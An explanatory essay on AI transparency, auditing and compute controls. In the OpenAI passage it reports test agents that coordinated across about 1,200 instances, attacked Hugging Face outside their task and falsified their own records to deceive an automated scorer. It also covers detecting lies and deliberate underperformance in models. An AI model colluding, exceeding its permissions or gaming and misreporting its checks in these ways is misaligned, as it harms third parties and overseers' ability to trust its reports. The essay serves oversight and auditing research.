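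Anthropic gave two main reasons for the policy. It worried about accelerating other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections, and its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It also gave a technical reason for hiding the limits, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could release a narrower, hidden safeguard sooner and with very few false alarms.

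The technical reason for secrecy has some merit, because a user who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one gets through. But the same is true of requests about hacking and biological weapons, and Anthropic made those safeguards visible. It is hard to see why frontier AI development needed more secrecy.

Anthropic soon changed the policy. On June 10 it told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It said that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Mowshowitz called the hidden limits a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours, but thought the company could legitimately restrict such use. Willison welcomed the change but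 said that dropping the whole category of refusals would be much better.

Public criticism worked quickly here because Anthropic had described the limits in writing. Otherwise, outsiders might have taken a long time to detect a change in three of every 10,000 requests, or might never have detected it. The company revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the revision in a list of changes at the front. The revised card no longer includes the original paragraph, so readers who want the exact wording have to find a copy someone else made.

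### Six days at OpenAI

A much larger incident followed a month later, in July 2026, when AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI investigated and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let three outside researchers form their own view of how the agents had behaved.

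Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. The two sides had agreed on seven questions at the start, including a final one that OpenAI asked to add.

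| Agreed question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they in use or meant for release? | About 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release; about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To complete security tasks by one permitted method; other agents later gave them further assignments |
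| What happened, and in what order? | Agents began using the main message board on July 8 and launched the main attack on July 11; activity fell sharply after many runs ended on July 12 |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | They recognized that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group cheat on the test |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, they looked for ways to falsify their own records, mainly to deceive the automated scorer |
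| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

A failed task doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks skill, because the task may be impossible to complete as intended. The test's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked by the intended method. To discover this, an outsider would need to examine the tasks as well as the model.

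The investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a system that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same thing again under different instructions or in a different setting. The investigators had to infer its tendencies from records of a single incident.

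They also depended on OpenAI to supply those records, and the first batch was misleadingly small, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data. OpenAI had apparently not tried to hide anything, but the investigation's conclusions might have been quite different if it had ended after the planned two days.

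The investigators checked how complete their final records were by trying to find the agent behind each of 100 random messages from the board. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity, although some transcripts were missing small parts. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified in small experiments. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

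Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

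OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It used this right to withhold some context about how the internal model had been trained and used, citing intellectual property. It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred. METR says at the start of its account that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This assurance is useful, but readers can't see the deletions and have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

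The published findings are embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI did not delete material to protect its reputation. The investigation's agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the deletions did. It covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. Jackson and Ford report that one OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and that another had found related evidence on June 27. Why nobody stopped the activity then is central to judging the company's controls, but that question was outside the investigation's scope.

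Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted a neutral body with the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. Cotra also said the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer.

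METR admits that the voluntary arrangement affected its work. It needs good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh account might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It also praises OpenAI for answering questions, inviting the team back twice and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts during a busy period. Both the praise and the criticism seem fair, because OpenAI was more open than it had to be and the investigators still had reason to be careful about offending it.

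### How much do companies disclose?

Investigations like this are rare, so outsiders mostly rely on what companies choose to publish. The best measure of that is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

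The table gives the percentage of available points that five of the companies earned on the subjects most relevant to limiting capabilities.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25 | 33 | 8 | 17 | 100 | 31 |
| Size, content and availability of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| Computing power | 0 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 100 | 26 |
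| Capabilities | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 40 |
| Risks | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 32 |
| Protections added after pretraining | 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 37 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly open about risks and protections but disclosed almost nothing about their data or computing power. Outsiders could therefore learn something about how the companies tested and restrained a model, but very little about what went into it, which they would need to know to tell whether the model never learned a skill.

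Test results were also hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published the results of capability tests, but only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a good score came from having seen the answers. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Only IBM gave enough detail for others to reproduce its risk tests.

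Some developers publish their models' weights but disclose little else. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26.

The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers rewrote most of the index in 2025, keeping only nine of the 100 items unchanged and making several others stricter. Fewer companies also cooperated. Seven of the 23 they contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before, and the researchers compiled Anthropic's report themselves from public sources. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

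The index is also a year old, so it covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 but not those released in 2026. It records whether a company disclosed something without verifying that the disclosure was true. Fable 5's system card would presumably have earned points for describing the hidden limits, although the affected users received no notice.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Companies withhold information for several reasons, some much better than others. The most common is competition, since a rival could save months of work if it knew which data a company used and how it trained its model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat computing power as a competitive advantage too, and the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

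IBM's score shows that a company can publish all of this and stay in business. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* takes the wide range of scores as evidence that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide pressures. That may be too strong a conclusion for the leading developers. IBM estimated that the model in question cost about $10 million to build, and its business customers may value openness more than top performance. A company whose main asset is a far more expensive frontier model has more to lose from disclosure.

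Still, competition is a better reason for hiding a training recipe than for hiding test conditions. A rival would gain little from learning how many attempts the testers made or whether the classifiers were on, but outsiders need those details to interpret a low score. The OpenAI redactions are harder to judge, because how the company trained its internal model may be a trade secret but may also explain why the agents behaved as they did.

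Fear of lawsuits, like competition, often keeps developers from disclosing information. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, so developers have a reason to say little about where their data came from. Wan and colleagues add that a company that reports its model's risks could be easier to sue if those risks cause harm. Fear of being sued hardly justifies this secrecy, because the people who would sue may have a legitimate complaint.

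Security is a stronger reason to withhold information. Details of how a company protects its weights could help a thief, and the exact rules of a classifier could help someone evade it, but a general description reveals much less. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their measures against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Anthropic's reversal on Fable 5 suggests that a company can tell users when a safeguard has acted without making it useless.

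People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so privacy justifies keeping conversations confidential, but not withholding totals. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations that describes what people use its models for without identifying users. Yet no company in the index gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model, and the average score for usage data was 25%. Privacy is also largely irrelevant to internal tests, because most of the material comes from the company and its models.

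Secrecy is most justified for the tests and filters themselves. A set of questions that measures skill at making biological weapons could teach a reader which steps matter, and a list of the documents removed from a corpus carries a similar risk. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which can make the test unreliable. The index is therefore somewhat unfair when it requires public code and prompts before it counts a risk test as reproducible, because a developer may score low for sensibly withholding a weapons test.

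But this danger can't explain why 11 of the 13 companies did not publish the code and prompts for their capability tests, most of which presumably cover harmless subjects such as mathematics and programming. Even for a dangerous subject, a company could publish the number of questions, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the range of scores while keeping the questions private. It could show the questions to outside experts in confidence. OpenAI did something similar when it let METR read unredacted transcripts that the public has never seen.

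## What access does an auditor need?

METR's investigators read more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI but could not run the model that had produced most of them. Most outside testers can run a model but see only its answers. An auditor checking a claimed limit on a model's capabilities needs different access to answer each of three questions: whether the limit exists, how the developer created it, and whether it would survive fine-tuning.

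With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as part of its internal activity or the probabilities it gave to possible next words. White-box access provides the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers other information about the model, including training data, code, documents, internal test results and conversations with staff.

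| Access | Does the limit exist? | How did it arise? | Does it survive fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | One success disproves it, but failures are weak evidence for it | Mostly guesswork, unless the model openly refuses | Unknown, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service |
| Grey-box | Somewhat better evidence, because visible reasoning may reveal an answer the model held back | A few clues | Unknown |
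| White-box | Good evidence, if determined attacks and fine-tuning both fail | The speed at which the skill returns is a clue | The auditor can test this directly |
| Outside-the-box | Records of how hard the developer tried to elicit the skill | Training records and earlier versions may settle it | The developer's own results, and the code to repeat them |

Suppose a developer says it filtered virology out of a model's corpus. A black-box auditor can ask virology questions and see whether the model fails to answer them. A white-box auditor can also fine-tune the model on virology papers, and if it learns the subject slowly, that fits the developer's account. But only someone who can examine the corpus can confirm that the filter ran and see what it missed.

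*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to January 2026 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access. They rarely, if ever, saw training data, a model's internals, or even basic documents about its training.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for giving auditors deeper access. Google had argued against direct access to source code in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

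One objection to relying on such tests is that auditors can't try every input, only the ones they think of. Some inputs that defeat a model's refusals look like gibberish, and a person would almost never find them. With white-box access, software can calculate which change to an input would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, make that change, and repeat. Black-box auditors can borrow some of these attacks. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on open models. But an attack built for one model may fail on another, so auditors learn little about a model's weaknesses when a borrowed attack fails.

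A black-box auditor also can't study a model such as Claude Fable 5 separately from the filters around it. If a developer knows the test questions, it can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't reliably help, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model tells liberal and conservative users what they want to hear. If she can only query the model, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't do this, but with internal access she can train a small program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is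 stronger evidence than a set of examples, though the program may have failed because she designed it badly.

For capability limits, the best argument for white-box access is that it allows fine-tuning. An auditor who can fine-tune the model may discover a suppressed skill before an attacker does. She also needs outside-the-box access to the developer's fine-tuning settings, since good ones can take weeks or months to find. Without them, her fine-tuning might fail because it was badly configured, and she might wrongly conclude that the limit is robust.

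All this shows that deeper access makes more tests possible, but not how much more accurate it makes an auditor's conclusions, or whether a larger budget for black-box testing would improve accuracy as much.

### What is deeper access worth?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They then varied three resources:

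- Access began with the model's final output, then added the numerical score or word probabilities behind it, then the model's hidden layers. These are the stages of computation between input and output, and the researchers revealed them in order, starting with the one closest to the output.
- Data meant the number of the model's responses available to the probe.
- Compute meant the size of the probe, from about 500 adjustable weights to 200,000.

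They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and looked for combinations that worked equally well. When two combinations work equally well, an auditor can substitute one resource for another.

In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes, and the probe saw between 4 and 100 responses at a time.

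In the second task, a dishonest developer secretly answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose each false response to give the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe had to tell false responses from honest ones.

The probe's third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

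The researchers scored the first task by the average error in the estimated gap. They scored the other two by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
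| Detecting false responses | AUROC rises by about 0.19 from 0.50 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further one | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

The fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor measuring it mainly needs more outputs. With 100 responses and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates. They were not enough to detect false responses, because a bare yes or no doesn't show what input produced it. With only the predictions, the probe did no better than chance, however much data it had. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped, plausibly because that layer keeps details of the input that later layers lose.

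Lie detection falls in between. On average, the probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data therefore nearly made up for the lack of a hidden layer. How well data could replace layers also varied by model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where extra data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that suits one model might require too much or too little access for another.

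The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. Even with full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made these results worse, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognize the instruction to deceive. This is discouraging for auditors trying to catch a model that underperforms on purpose, since they are unlikely to have labeled examples of the exact deception they are looking for.

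None of the three tasks measures a dangerous capability. Two use tiny classifiers with five input features each, and the third uses a public collection of lies. The experiments also went no further than access to the model's internal activity, so they don't test the value of fine-tuning, training data or documents, which matter most for learning how a limit arose and whether it will last. A better probe might also get more from the same resources.

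The results still suggest a reasonable way to divide an auditor's requests. Measuring how often a model succeeds at a hacking task is a bit like measuring a fairness gap, because an auditor can do it from outputs alone, and more attempts make the estimate more precise. Checking that a company hasn't secretly substituted a weaker model is more like detecting false responses, and probably requires access to the model's internals. A developer that won't share its weights can at least allow far more queries. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who struggle with very low query limits, or whose results become useless when a company changes the model partway through. A company could fix both problems without revealing trade secrets.

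### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers reasonably fear that white-box access will leak their weights. To reduce this risk, they could give auditors a remote interface for running any procedure on the model without copying it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Such an interface is hard to build because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some results that look harmless. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. In mergers, "clean teams" read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work under similar rules, with penalties for leaks.

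These arrangements protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the evaluator has secrets too. Let P be the information that each side wants to keep private and R the information that each side requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

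P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator and a model's owner each need something that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need a helpful-only version of the model, which the owner is reluctant to share. The owner may want to watch the evaluation, but anyone who watches can read the test questions and could train the next model on them. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private ones.

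An owner that knows the test can also prepare for it. Volkswagen installed software in some cars that recognized an official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI company would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the system throughout. Some companies offer not to store a customer's data, but an evaluator cannot verify that they keep the promise.

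A neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets and tell each only what it needs to know, if developers would accept one. Secure hardware could serve a similar purpose by running the evaluator's questions on the developer's model in a sealed part of a chip. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this made by OpenMined, a privacy group, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could only run standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. They also knew of no cryptographic method that would prove a developer was not recording an evaluator's queries.

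But too much secrecy can make an audit worse. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if they waste some time rediscovering what its developer already knows. As a compromise, the developer could help with elicitation on practice questions while the evaluator keeps the real ones private.

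### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to much deeper access, with outside evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. Such an evaluator could ask which cybersecurity tasks Anthropic left out of a model's training and see that decision being made, instead of inferring it from test scores.

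Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work and that SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, was another evaluator. METR sent six employees, and Anthropic gave them desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. The consulting company Accenture will also provide some of the evaluators through its AI business, Faculty.

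An auditor may not be able to publish all the evidence it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Under the agreed rules, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

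These rules are a safeguard because they stop a company from concealing that it withheld information, but they don't let readers check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so anyone who accepts its conclusions is trusting its interpretation of evidence they can't see.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that a right to redact undermines the whole arrangement. Amodei has promised that Anthropic won't redact a finding just because it is unfavorable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redactions to depend on politics and commerce. Krywko quotes both Chiodo and Edwards in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Edwards also calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that auditors who join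 the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Yet he also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless if nobody can explain them. It is hard to give auditors that access without risking capture.

SE Gyges (2026) asks, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, whether METR is such a check and argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. Anthropic's power to remove METR is a more serious problem than the social ties, because readers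 can allow for ties that METR discloses, but disclosure won't help if Anthropic withdraws METR's access.

Working inside the company might even affect the tests, since an evaluator using a staff account may not see quite what a customer sees. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically, though the effects were small on average.

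The alternative to embedding evaluators in the company is to use more outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. They can use different methods, disagree in public, and catch mistakes that a single team would miss. For tests of what a model can do, a dozen outside groups with generous query limits might well be more useful than one embedded group. But outside groups can't see how the company trained the model or be sure that they tested the version it sells. Embedded evaluators could check both and let the outside groups concentrate on the model's abilities.

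Evaluators of either kind can draw the wrong conclusion if they examine the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may control its main product well while running a riskier model internally, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face attack. They want auditors to examine the whole company, and to assume the worst if it refuses access without a good reason.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

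Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, but there are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

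An auditor who wants to be hired again may avoid harsh findings. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the company still chooses whom to hire next time. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that limit, because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

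Accenture is less exposed to this problem because it has many other clients. But it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in whether they trust the products. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend strictly separating auditing from consulting.

They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for lenient auditors, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine. Some of these rules would exclude many of the best-qualified people in this small field, because they have recently worked for an AI company or still own part of one. As a compromise, a former employee could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor with no such ties.

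Government evaluators avoid most of the financial conflicts. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, as it did with early versions of Claude Opus 5. Brundage and colleagues report that earlier tests by the institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed. In some of these tests, the government testers saw models' written reasoning and internal documents that most private evaluators did not see. But governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and relying on them alone would give one institution a lot of power over AI. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under a public body that could inspect their work and revoke their credentials, like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

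### How many thorough audits are possible?

To make clear how much an audit can prove, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with written reasoning visible and filters switched off; a few documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
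| 2 | Months | Grey-box; some training data and logs; interviews with staff | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | White-box; all training data and any decision the auditor asks about | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

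An auditor at level 1 can find a dangerous skill that standard tests bring out, but has to trust the developer's account of how it trained the model. At level 2, the auditor also repeats some of the developer's own tests, looks for deliberate underperformance and checks that the audited model matches the one on sale. Level 2 is therefore roughly the minimum for checking a claim such as "we left this skill out". In January 2026 only level 1 was practical, and Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is in some ways deeper than level 2 requires, but METR's report came out only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement.

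These costs are small for a frontier developer, but qualified people are much harder to find. Chiodo says that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. At the start of 2026, only a handful of specialist evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, had some access to private information, along with the British and American government institutes. Demand for auditors will grow further when Illinois begins requiring annual independent audits in 2028.

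Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to help with audits, including graduate students, who often have the technical skills and could use the income. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Without it, a small firm could face a ruinous lawsuit if its honest findings lowered a developer's share price, so it might reasonably refuse to audit the riskiest models, which most need auditing.

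## Can controls on computing power limit what models can do?

A government that regulates chips can influence what a developer trains without seeing the model, whereas an auditor can examine a model only if its developer allows it. Pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them designed by Nvidia.

Chips are easier to govern than data or ideas, the other main ingredients of a model. Anyone with access to a data set can quickly copy it. A training method spreads when a researcher publishes it or changes jobs. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and very few companies can make advanced ones.

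Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images and building permits. It estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator who supervised those five companies would cover most of the supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power leading developers use, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored zero for disclosing such information in the 2025 transparency index.

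### Four kinds of control

Regulators measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Control | How it works | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | A developer takes on legal duties if a training run exceeds a set number of FLOP | In force in the EU (10^25) and California (10^26); a US federal threshold (10^26) ended in January 2025 |
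| Reporting by cloud providers | Companies that rent out chips report large clusters or check who their customers are | A US federal reporting duty ended in January 2025; export rules still require some customer checks |
| Restrictions on chip sales | Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to certain countries or companies | In force in the US, which extended them on November 19, 2026 |
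| Cap on training runs | Nobody may train a model above a set size | Only proposed |

A compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties, such as testing their models and reporting the results, but it does not limit the size of a training run. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to European Commission guidelines (2025). On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

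With cloud reporting, a government can learn about a large training run from someone other than the developer. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, combined cloud reporting with a threshold above which developers had to report their own training runs, set at 10^26 FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud providers had to report on clusters that had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*.

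Some researchers want cloud companies to check their customers much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that these checks suit the training of models better than their everyday use. A customer who rents thousands of chips for months is easy to identify. Everyday use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, and monitoring them would intrude far more on people's privacy.

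### Who can get the chips?

Export restrictions are the strictest controls in force because they can stop a company from getting the chips at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has gradually tightened them since October 2022, mainly to slow the development of advanced AI in China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply companies headquartered in China at sites in other countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026, after confusion about which rules it was enforcing.

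The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it has since rescinded most of it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. Officials had presumed they would deny license applications for these sales, but they began to judge each one separately.

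The conditions on those licenses show that chip policy has several aims. According to the Federal Register, an exporter must certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures, that the United States has enough of the chips, and that the sale won't take factory capacity away from American customers. The last two conditions protect American buyers and do little to limit what anyone's models can do.

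A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could still try to rent them abroad. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers later. The rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from the embargoed countries to train advanced models.

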